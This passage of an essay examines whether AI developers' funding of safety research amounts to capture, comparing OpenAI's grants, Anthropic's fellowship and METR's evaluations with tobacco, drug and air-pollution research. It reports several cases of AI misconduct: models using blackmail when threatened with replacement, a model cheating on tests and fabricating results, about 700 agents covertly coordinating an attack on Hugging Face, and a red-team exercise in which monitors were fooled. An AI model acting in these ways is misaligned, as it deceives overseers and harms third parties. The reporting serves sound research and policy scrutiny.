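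Other changes made adoption at OpenAI look even less likely. The Next Web, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that the company also closed its AGI-readiness team and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. Some of the expertise went elsewhere. Jan Leike, who contributed to the Fast Grants announcement, now endorses Anthropic's fellowship on its application page.

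The number of papers that OpenAI's grants produced is unknown. No full list of the 50 grantees is known, so an outsider would have to search university announcements and the acknowledgements in papers, and would miss any author who did not mention the grant. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own programme, the Alignment Project, easier to check. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and published the full list of the 60 winners, so in a few years anyone can look up what those researchers wrote.

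It is also unknown how much safety research these grants added, as the Oxford award shows. Venhoff was already a doctoral student in a well-established group. Without the grant, he might have done the same research with other money, done less of it, or chosen another subject. Another possible source of money was Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025) reports that it put $10 million, as much as the whole Fast Grants programme, into 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Schmidt might have paid for some of the same work without OpenAI, though perhaps a year or more later.

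### What Anthropic's fellows found

Anthropic's fellowship has produced much more published work to examine. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of its more than 200 fellows, or at least 130 people, have published work from their fellowship. Several fellows can share a paper, so there may be far fewer papers than published fellows. In a notice on a University of Chicago website, Anthropic reports a figure of over 80 per cent for one early cohort. The overall figure may be lower only because recent fellows have not had time to finish.

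One of the fellowship's projects was a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues of "subliminal learning", in which one AI model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, the researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which studies the same effect, gives an example with cats.

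Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. According to Anthropic, this happens even when researchers rigorously filter the data, but only when teacher and student share a base model, the version that exists before a developer gives the model its particular character. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. If an older model had a hidden fault, a developer could delete every objectionable sentence it had written and still pass the fault on. As a precaution, developers could use a teacher built on a different base model.

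Other researchers have been able to test the result, and it does not depend on one company's models or one team's work. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues then demonstrated it in Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-4B.

The cause of subliminal learning is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that requires less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is correct, the original experiments could still be sound, but developers who train models in other ways would have less reason to worry about the effect. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.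 Outsiders can repeat the experiments on OpenAI's models, but they cannot check whether LoRA explains the results.

The study was only mildly unwelcome to Anthropic. It exposed a weakness in a common training method, which matters to every developer, but did not single out Claude. It also gave Anthropic early warning of the problem.

A second project, on "agentic misalignment", was potentially more embarrassing. Fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. The fellows then threatened a model with replacement or set up a conflict between its goals and the company's. Models from several developers behaved harmfully, and some used blackmail. Every company that sells AI agents has some reason to dislike that result. But companies don't lose customers to one another over a fault that all their models share,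 and the finding supports Anthropic's public case that safety research is urgent.

The simulation shows that models can behave this way but does not measure how often they would in an ordinary office. The researchers built situations that put pressure on the models, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It is unknown whether independent teams have reproduced the result.

Some fellows produced tools instead of warnings. One group developed and released software for making "attribution graphs", which partly reveal the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. A researcher can use a graph to guess what a feature of the model does, then change the strength of that feature and see whether the answer changes as expected. The software supports only certain models, but outsiders can use it without Anthropic's permission, though it is not known how many do.

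The clearest case of adoption is within Anthropic. A fellow developed a method of responding quickly to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method lets a developer block a whole class of similar attacks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it uses for models it considers more dangerous. If the method works as described, it is a real gain in safety, but Anthropic is judging its own safeguards. A company could also have paid its own staff to do this kind of research.

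Fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, so their work is easier to reproduce than much of the research done inside a developer. But like other outsiders, they seldom see a developer's training data or internal records.

### Where the fellows went, and what they would have done otherwise

Anthropic designed the fellowship programme partly to add safety research capacity that would not otherwise exist. In the original announcement, Anthropic said that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. The fellowship has clearly expanded that kind of collaboration and has taken people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity who might not have found another way into the field.

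Over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. The company adds that it has helped "many more" to work on safety at other organisations, but gives no number. No independent follow-up of former fellows' careers is known, so it is unclear how many of the rest stayed in the field.

Even a complete record of former fellows' jobs would not show what the fellowship changed. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows were working on safety a year later. If 70 of them would have worked on safety anyway, the fellowship added ten people to the field, but if only 30 would have, it added 50. The programme accepts few of its applicants, so many of those it chooses probably had other good options, some of them in AI safety.

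Applicants who narrowly missed a place offer a rough comparison. If 55 of 100 such applicants were working on safety a year later, against 80 of 100 fellows, the fellowship would appear to have added 25 people. With groups of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 because of chance variation. The estimate would be too high if the selectors were good at choosing committed applicants, who were more likely to enter the field anyway. Anthropic could avoid this problem by drawing lots for the last few places among applicants it rated equally, then following those who won a place and those who didn't.

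Whether the research would have happened without the fellowship is a separate question from whether the fellows would have entered the field anyway. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, so if a fellow had not taken one, a staff member might have done it later. Mentors also spend time on fellows that they could have spent on their own experiments. A fellowship might therefore produce a result six months sooner rather than make it possible. The earlier result can still be valuable when new models appear every few months, because a warning may arrive before developers release the model it concerns.

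Hiring fellows can also reduce the number of safety researchers who are independent of the developer. Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join Anthropic, and 15 of those would otherwise have worked at universities or nonprofits. All 15 still work on safety, but they can no longer criticise Anthropic without criticising their employer. They may nevertheless do more for safety there than anywhere else, because they have better access to models and colleagues who can act on their results.

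Independent organisations compete with AI developers for the same people. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, explains that it needs staff who understand how developers train their models and build their safeguards, because developers' arguments about safety increasingly depend on these details. METR must therefore hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. A developer-funded fellowship could help METR if it trains more such people than its sponsor hires, but it could make recruitment harder if it mainly introduces the best candidates to the sponsor.

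### METR's terms and what it published in 2026

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It depends on developers for access to models, but not for money. Its funding comes from foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers. However, the companies give it "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying for the text they process.

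Developers' help is most important for closed models. METR lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of which it carried out in partnership with companies. The other three concerned open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering). OpenAI also answered questions about its own risk assessment.

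METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, but so few long tasks remained that the plausible range ran from 13 hours to more than 11,000. METR did not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement.

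This adverse finding appears to have been correct. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its own document on the model that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. But because OpenAI was making the same criticism itself, it had less reason to block METR's, so the publication is weaker evidence of METR's freedom. METR's conclusions were also partly favourable to OpenAI. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying in part on test scores from OpenAI, and it was reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's bad behaviour and shared information about it.

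METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

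The investigation METR published in August concerned a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), only one or two agents had previously been thought responsible.

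METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. That would pay for more than two years of computing for one Anthropic fellow, at $15,000 a month. A donor could have covered that cost, but could not have supplied the records of the agents' reasoning or permission to process text at up to ten times METR's initial speed limit.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They put all other questions out of scope, so METR could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed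 nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The access fell short of what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In August the team spoke with nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. But when the team found gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and expanded the collection from about 285 transcripts.

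The volume of material also weakened the findings because METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. The investigators caught it making errors and describing agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their count of the agents is probably more reliable than their explanation of the agents' behavior, because they could trace messages to the agents that sent them.

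METR made corrections in response to OpenAI's feedback, and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and acknowledged that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This is rare direct evidence that the need for future access can influence how researchers write, even when they take no money and are willing to publish bad news.

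The investigation still told the public much more about the incident than it would otherwise have learned from an outside source, and OpenAI used it to prepare its own report. Other work by METR gives developers more specific help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. In one exercise, which METR describes in its June progress report, a researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Developers can therefore make such attempts much harder by monitoring an agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

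METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, for others to use, including at least one government unit. Outsiders can use Hawk without accepting METR's judgement of any particular model. The free tokens that developers give METR support its engineering as well as its evaluations, but it is unknown how much they contributed to Hawk.

### Adverse findings and the studies nobody ran

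Published adverse findings are good evidence that a sponsor will tolerate some criticism, but they do not show which questions researchers never pursued. Someone who could compare the 2,650 proposals that the Fast Grants programme turned down with the 50 it accepted might be able to tell whether OpenAI had avoided certain subjects.

METR's August investigation is unusual because it lists the questions it left out. Readers can see that one of them was how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and can ask for another investigation, but they cannot tell what the answer would have been.

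In the table, "unknown" means that no public evidence is known.

| Test | Superalignment Fast Grants | Anthropic Fellows Program | METR's work with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reproducible | Unknown | Another team reproduced subliminal learning, but its cause is in dispute; unknown for agentic misalignment | OpenAI acknowledged the cheating found in June; outsiders cannot repeat the August investigation without its records |
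| Would not have existed without the support | Unknown | Unknown | Very likely for work that needed private access; donors could have replaced the credits |
| Usable by people other than the sponsor | Unknown | Yes, for the software that traces a model's internal steps | Yes, for the published reports and Hawk |
| Adopted by someone | Unknown | Yes, by Anthropic for its jailbreak defences; extent of outside use unknown | Yes, by OpenAI for its own incident report; Hawk's users include at least one government unit |
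| Adverse findings published | Unknown | Yes, about models from several developers | Yes, subject to OpenAI's review and power to redact |

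## Whether usefulness answers the charge of capture

Some developer-funded safety research has been useful. One Anthropic fellow's method helps block jailbreaks, and the public learned how about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face partly because OpenAI let METR investigate. A defender of such funding can use this record to reject the tobacco comparison altogether. The defender would argue that the tobacco companies did wrong because they paid for science to cast doubt on a known harm, while AI developers pay for true, usable research. On this view, developers want true results because their products have to work, and few others could pay for the research.

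### The premises of the argument

Good historical evidence supports the premise that tobacco funding was wrong because it promoted doubt. The council paid for sound immunology, which would have harmed nobody if the companies had admitted that cigarettes cause cancer. Fossil fuel companies later did something similar. The National Academies quote David Michaels, who wrote *Doubt Is Their Product*, on companies whose internal papers showed a very accurate understanding of climate change. Those companies still funded groups that claimed too little was known to act.

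But tobacco money also did harm that had little to do with denying danger. Three tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research to "distract" from the evidence on second-hand smoke, according to a commentary from the University of Sydney (2019). Companies also used their seats on the Tobacco Working Group to oppose research into quitting. An AI developer that has never denied a danger could still do either.

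The premise that funded safety research is true and usable is easier to check. For example, another team has reproduced subliminal learning. However, successes like this one come from individual projects, and capture concerns a whole field. In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott place sponsorship bias at the level of individual studies and scientists, and industrial selection and distraction at the level of the literature and the research community.

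Developers do have commercial reasons to want the truth. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), an essay on how scholars judge industry-funded science, gives the example of research oil and gas companies use for exploration. A company that drills in the wrong place because its geologists told it what it wanted to hear will lose money. Similarly, a developer will struggle to sell an AI agent that leaks its customers' records.

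This incentive covers only the harm the developer expects to pay for. Suppose a fault in a model would cost its developer $10 million in lost sales and other people $500 million, and $50 million of research would prevent it. The research is well worth doing, but the developer would lose $40 million by funding it. Lawsuits could change that by making the developer pay for more of the damage. A company can also want accurate results and keep them to itself. According to Michaels, the oil industry had accurate climate science as well as accurate geology.

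The last premise, that few others could support this research, is correct about access to closed models, which no donor can buy, but less convincing about money. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research* reports that the UK's Alignment Project typically awards between £50,000 and £1 million. A public programme can therefore fund projects about as large as a typical Superalignment Fast Grant does, although OpenAI also contributes to the Alignment Project.

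Even where only a developer can support a line of research, that fact does little to defend the funding against the charge of capture. It may be a good reason for a researcher to accept the developer's support, but it also makes the developer's choices matter more, because no other funder can take up the questions the developer leaves out.

### Two identical studies

Suppose a developer and a public body each pay a team to test the same safeguard, and the teams publish identical papers reporting that it works. Many people would trust the developer-funded paper less. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of American adults said they trusted findings less if an industry group had funded the research, 32 per cent said it made no difference, and 10 per cent said they trusted them more.

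Someone who had watched everything both teams did would have no reason to prefer either paper, but most readers see only what the teams publish. Suppose a working safeguard passes the test 80 per cent of the time, a useless one passes 20 per cent of the time, and a reader starts out thinking the safeguard is as likely to work as to be useless. If the public body paid for one test and would have published either result, a pass should raise the reader's confidence in the safeguard to 80 per cent.

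Now suppose the developer paid for three tests and would publish one passing result and hide the rest. A useless safeguard has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once, and a working one 99 per cent. The same paper should therefore raise the reader's confidence to only 67 per cent.

The remaining worry is about unpublished studies, and it applies to any funder that hides results. Public funding also does not guarantee neutrality. Undark reports that some scientists who take food industry grants accuse independent nutrition researchers of "white hat bias", a distortion caused by zeal against industry.

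If a useless safeguard passed a test by chance, repeating the test would help, because the safeguard would usually fail the next time. If the team had chosen a bad test, repeating it could give the same wrong answer every time, so someone would have to challenge the choice of test. *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022) similarly finds that transparency and reproducibility have significant limitations as standards for industry-funded work, and that effective criticism is more promising.

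### A harmless cigarette

If one of the tobacco council's grantees had discovered in the 1960s how to make a harmless cigarette, the council would deserve credit for saving many lives. The complaint that it studied the wrong subjects would lose much of its force, since research on quitting might have saved fewer people.

The companies' statements about the cigarettes already on sale would still have been false. Suppose a product kills 1,000 customers a year, and honest warnings would halve the deaths. Its maker denies the danger for ten years while its grantees look for a harmless version, which they eventually find. The discovery saves lives every year from then on, but 5,000 people have already died because of the denial. The company could have warned its customers and paid for the same research.

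The company's word would also not be enough to show that the new cigarette was harmless. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so independent scientists would have to follow smokers for a long time to be confident. Similarly, if an AI developer's grantees invent a reliable safeguard, the developer still owes an honest account of the models it sells without it, and outsiders still need to be able to test the models that have it.

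### A field that never asks whether to sell

Suppose researchers answer every question about a product well except whether the company should sell it yet. A defender could reply that science cannot answer that question, because it depends on how people weigh benefits against risks. This is partly right, but to weigh them, people need to know how likely the product is to do serious harm and how much they would lose by waiting.

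Suppose releasing an AI model is worth 1 to the public if the model is safe and −19 if it is not. Release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 5 per cent. Now suppose researchers find a safeguard that cuts this chance from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected value of release | Expected value of no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 20% | −3.0 | 0 |
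| After the research | 8% | −0.6 | 0 |

If the developer would have released the model anyway, the research does a great deal of good. But if regulators would have blocked the release and allow it because of the research, the public is worse off than without the research. In that case the safeguard works as its inventors claimed, but the regulators make a mistake because nobody has measured the remaining risk and compared it with the benefits.

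The remaining worry, that funders set the research agenda, faces a philosophical objection. *What, Me Worry?* quotes the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, who doubts that "the epistemically correct research agenda" exists. If she is right, it is hard to say what a skewed field has departed from. The essay replies that some agendas may be harmful even if no single agenda is correct. The invented example does not depend on there being an ideal agenda either, because the regulators lack a fact they need for a particular decision.

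### Drug companies as a better comparison

Drug companies resemble AI developers more closely than tobacco companies do in that many of their products help people, and they need research to find out which ones. *What, Me Worry?* gives the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, including the partnership between Oxford and AstraZeneca, as an example of the great benefits of industry science. Yet the Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored drug trials tend to favour their sponsors, so a body of research can be both useful and biased.

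A company can also mislead doctors about a drug after competent scientists have found a problem. The same essay recounts the philosopher Justin Biddle's analysis of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Several of Merck's researchers raised concerns about the safety data years before Vioxx came off the market, while the company publicly maintained that the drug was safe.

Even accurate research can do harm when a company sells its product more widely. The book *Ghost Managed Medicine* describes an "inverse benefit law", by which a drug's ratio of benefits to risks tends to worsen as efforts are made to enlarge its market. Suppose a drug prevents 100 deaths and causes 10 among 10,000 severely ill patients. The company then persuades doctors to give it to 90,000 people with milder illness, among whom it prevents 50 deaths and causes 90. The original trial was correct, but the added use causes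 more deaths than it prevents. A developer could likewise test an AI agent properly on office work and then sell it for tasks where mistakes are far more dangerous.

The comparison between drug companies and AI developers is weaker for the decision to sell. An American drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that its evidence is good enough before it can market a new drug. AI developers in the United States have not needed comparable approval to release a model. The drug industry's record therefore shows that useful research can be slanted even when a regulator checks it.

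### Holman and Elliott's survey and its critics

Scholars disagree about industry funding partly because they study different things. In 2018 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Kevin Elliott surveyed work on the subject in the philosophy of science. According to *What, Me Worry?*, their survey follows the stages of research and describes how a company can distort each one. A company can promote concepts that suit it, for instance by encouraging doctors to treat ordinary suffering as a disease. It can also fund research on convenient questions, choose favourable methods, and interpret the results in its favour or withhold them.

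Specialists in research policy, many of them in economics departments and business schools, tend to be much more positive. Perkmann and colleagues reviewed thirty years of the field's findings on academics who work with companies. These academics generally publish more, and in more prestigious journals. But one study found that productivity fell once more than about 30 to 40 per cent of a researcher's projects involved industry. Researchers with industry funding were also twice as likely to refuse requests to share data, methods or materials.

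The reviews by Holman and Elliott and by Perkmann and colleagues each cite more than 100 works but share no sources. *What, Me Worry?* argues that each group of scholars has a blind spot. Policy researchers count papers and citations, which cannot show whether the science was sound. The paper gives the example of a trial of remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment. The trial was cited over 500 times in three months, but those citations could not show whether the investigators were right to stop it early or to change its main measure of success.

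Philosophers tend to start from scandals, mostly in research that regulators could use to restrict a product, where a company has the most reason to interfere. They have paid much less attention to the research companies use to develop products, where an inaccurate result may hurt the company itself.

Both criticisms apply to the debate about AI. Anthropic's count of fellows who have published cannot show that its funding is good for the field, and the tobacco councils are an extreme case that critics chose because so much went wrong. AI safety research also includes both kinds of science that the essay distinguishes. Work that makes an agent follow instructions resembles product development, and developers have good reason to want it done honestly. A study of whether a model is too dangerous to release is closer to a drug trial, because an unfavorable result could keep the company from releasing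 its product. Developer funding for that kind of study calls for more caution, even if the same researchers do both.

### Good research as reputation

A company that pays for good research earns some credit for it. If nobody gave developers that credit, they would probably fund less. But credit for one activity can spread to others. Tobacco companies gained respectability from Nobel laureates whose work had nothing to do with cigarettes. Papers by a developer's research fellows could likewise make the public more willing to believe the developer's claim that its next model is safe.

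OpenAI's Safety Fellowship also brought publicity long before it could produce research. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2026, ten months before fellows had to deliver anything and a few hours after *The New Yorker* published a critical investigation of the company. According to The Next Web, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in the investigation that OpenAI had deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement in tax filings, and that when they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". OpenAI had disbanded another safety group, its Mission Alignment team, that February. On social media, Farrow drew attention to the timing of the fellowship announcement.

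OpenAI published good news about safety on a day when it had bad news to answer. The timing does not show that the company chose the day for that reason, and it is even weaker evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship to distract from the article. OpenAI gave no reason for the date. The journalists had contacted the company before they published, so it knew an article was coming. But it had offered grants to outside safety researchers as early as 2023, and it had other announcements to make that week. On the same day, Fortune ran a story about OpenAI's new policy proposals, which critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

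The less often OpenAI makes such announcements, the more the coincidence suggests deliberate timing. Suppose a company that was not responding to the article was equally likely to announce its fellowship on any of 20 working days, and a company that wanted to answer the article would certainly choose that day. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of deliberate timing should raise that to about 69 per cent. But if the company publishes something flattering about safety every week, the chance of a coincidence is one in five, and the reader should raise the estimate only to about 36 per cent.

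Dated drafts or OpenAI's contract with Constellation would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI picked the day to weaken the article's effect. Proof that it did would not make the fellows' research any worse, but it would be a reason to ignore the announcement and judge OpenAI's commitment to safety by what it spends and what it lets outsiders publish.

### Research as a reason to delay rules

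Companies and politicians can also cite research, or the need for more of it, as a reason to delay regulation. Sometimes they are right, since a rule based on poor evidence may be expensive and miss the real danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* shows how hard it can be to tell good reasons from bad ones by their wording. It compares a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed any action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The members accepted that the risks might justify precautions but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and also called for an evidence-based approach.

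The two statements sound alike, but by 1965 scientists had already agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI models would cause mass casualties. A call for more evidence can be sensible when a harm is uncertain, even if the same call would be unreasonable about a known harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* itself warns against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp. Neither of these quotations relies on research that a developer paid for.

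Its stronger argument is that some rules produce evidence. A law that makes developers investigate and disclose risks helps governments find out whether stricter limits are necessary, so a lack of evidence is a reason to pass it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from tobacco. The companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the first federal requirement, in 1966, was a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous". Regulators did not make the companies share what they knew. Safety grants are therefore a poor reason to delay disclosure rules, however good the funded research is.

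OpenAI now funds research that it expects lawmakers to use. On 8 September 2026, two months before it promised money to the research network on AI and children, it offered up to $5 million for studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) says the company may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT or that can inform "near- or medium-term policy and regulatory decisions". Internal experts and advisors review the applications. They consider, among other things, whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if these are unfavourable to AI companies, and how well it complements OpenAI's own research agenda.

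Grantees must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. The company could therefore learn a study's likely findings well before legislators do. It could ask legislators to wait for the final results if the early findings were reassuring, or use the time to fix the product or prepare its case against new rules if they were not. The terms allow any of these, so the best way to judge the grants is by what OpenAI does with the findings.

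A separate set of grants goes to organisations that advise governments directly. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in API credits. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. OpenAI invited them to challenge its assumptions and wrote that governments should be ready to use targeted regulation among other tools.

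Nine of the 14 projects are about economic opportunity and five are about resilience. One of the five, from the Institute for Security and Technology, comes close to the question of when a developer should stop. It will define warning signs that an AI system's self-improvement is getting out of control and match them to coordinated responses. None of the published summaries includes a plan to study whether developers should delay releasing new models. OpenAI is unlikely to buy anyone's opinion with such small sums, but it can help decide which proposals have a detailed report behind them when legislators look for ideas.

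Developers' submissions to legislatures and regulators would be better evidence of how they use funded research. A fair search would start with the studies a developer had paid for and record each time the developer cited one, whether the citation was for or against a rule, and whether the developer disclosed the funding. The search should include citations in favour of regulation, because a study in which AI models resort to blackmail could easily support a call for stricter rules. It would also need to continue into 2027, when OpenAI's policy grantees are due to report.

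Lawmakers can test a request for delay without waiting for such a search. They can ask the company which finding would persuade it to accept the rule and when the study will be finished.

### Three verdicts on a grant

A reader might decide that a grant paid for worthless work, that the work was good but the field is skewed, or that the work was good and the field is better off. Calling the work worthless requires showing that its results were wrong or that nobody could use them. The sugar industry's search for a vaccine against tooth decay might meet that test. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack clearly does not, even though OpenAI limited its questions.

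A skew in a research field is harder to recognise when the field produces good work. A reader who looked only at the National Caries Program's successful treatments, for example, would not have noticed that the food test was missing.

A grant can leave a field better off even if it makes the field more lopsided, as long as it brings in new people and does not draw researchers away from neglected subjects. Even then, the public can be worse off if the new research leads regulators to allow the release of an AI system that is still too dangerous.

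Readers who agree about the quality of Anthropic's fellowship research could still disagree about whether the fellowship is a form of capture. To settle that, they would need to know what the fellows would have studied without Anthropic's funding, and whether anyone else is paying for research that Anthropic would rather not see.

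## Arrangements meant to keep funded research independent

A funder can control research by choosing the questions, picking the researchers, controlling the data and access they need, deciding whether results are published, and deciding whether the funding continues. A company that gives up all five powers only provides money, but one that keeps even a single power can still steer the research considerably. For example, it could let academics study and publish whatever they liked, but pick academics who were unlikely to ask awkward questions.

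Checking these powers would have missed some of the problems with the tobacco research councils. The companies had given up one of the most important powers by letting independent scientists pick the researchers for ordinary grants, but they still controlled the budget and could describe the programme to the public however they liked. Arm's-length funding, in which someone other than the sponsor chooses the projects and controls publication, can protect research from a sponsor, but it does not stop the sponsor from misleading the public.

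### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has taken industry money for more than forty years under rules meant to keep industry out of the science. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and according to Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, they produced "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better way, and the institute opened in 1980 with money from the agency and the companies.

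The sponsors have most of their influence at the start. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of directors, and they advise on the priorities in the institute's five-year research plan. The board appoints a Research Committee without asking the sponsors, and the committee selects studies by open competition. According to the record of the EPA's latest grant on HigherGov, a database of US government awards, outside experts score each application before the committee chooses, and the board reviews how the committee made its choices before approving the final list.

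A separate Review Committee examines the finished work. Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, with the Review Committee's commentary on each study. This addresses selective reporting more directly than disclosing the funder does, because a researcher who ran ten analyses and published only one would still have to report the other nine.

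The institute takes no positions on policy. Greenbaum, its former president, explains that the board worried people might read later results as support for a position the institute had already taken.

The choice of sponsors probably protects the institute as much as its committees do. The EPA sets pollution limits that the vehicle makers have to meet, so each has reason to complain if the board favours the other. The cigarette companies that paid for the tobacco research councils, by contrast, all had much the same interests.

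### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute is best known for checking other people's research. The Six Cities study, which Harvard scientists published in 1993, followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. Mortality was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the difference was associated with fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. A second study, of 552,138 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society, found a difference of 17 per cent. The EPA relied partly on the two studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997.

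The findings could be expensive for companies that generated electricity from fossil fuels. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the study faced aggressive scrutiny as "secret science" because the researchers would not release participants' personal health data, which they had promised to keep confidential. Critics could reasonably object that the government was basing a costly rule on numbers nobody else could check.

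Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to give the team it chose access to their data. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the board appointed an expert panel under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions for the team to test, but the expert panel supervised the work and a different panel reviewed the results.

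Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the larger study, compared with 1.17. The team then looked for ways the results might be wrong. It added data about people that the original published analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and data about cities, such as income and temperature.

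Most of these changes made little difference. The association weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for the tendency of neighbouring cities to resemble one another. In the Six Cities data, it also fell substantially, but did not disappear, when the team accounted for the general decline in pollution over the study period. The team concluded that the original findings stood. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind can prove that air pollution causes deaths.

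The finding was bad for industry, and the institute published it in full. But the companies with the most to lose ran power stations, while the institute's industrial sponsors made vehicles and engines. Its other sponsor, the EPA, had already used the original results to justify a rule. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that an institute with industry money can confirm something industry dislikes, but weaker evidence that such an institute would publish a result all its sponsors disliked.

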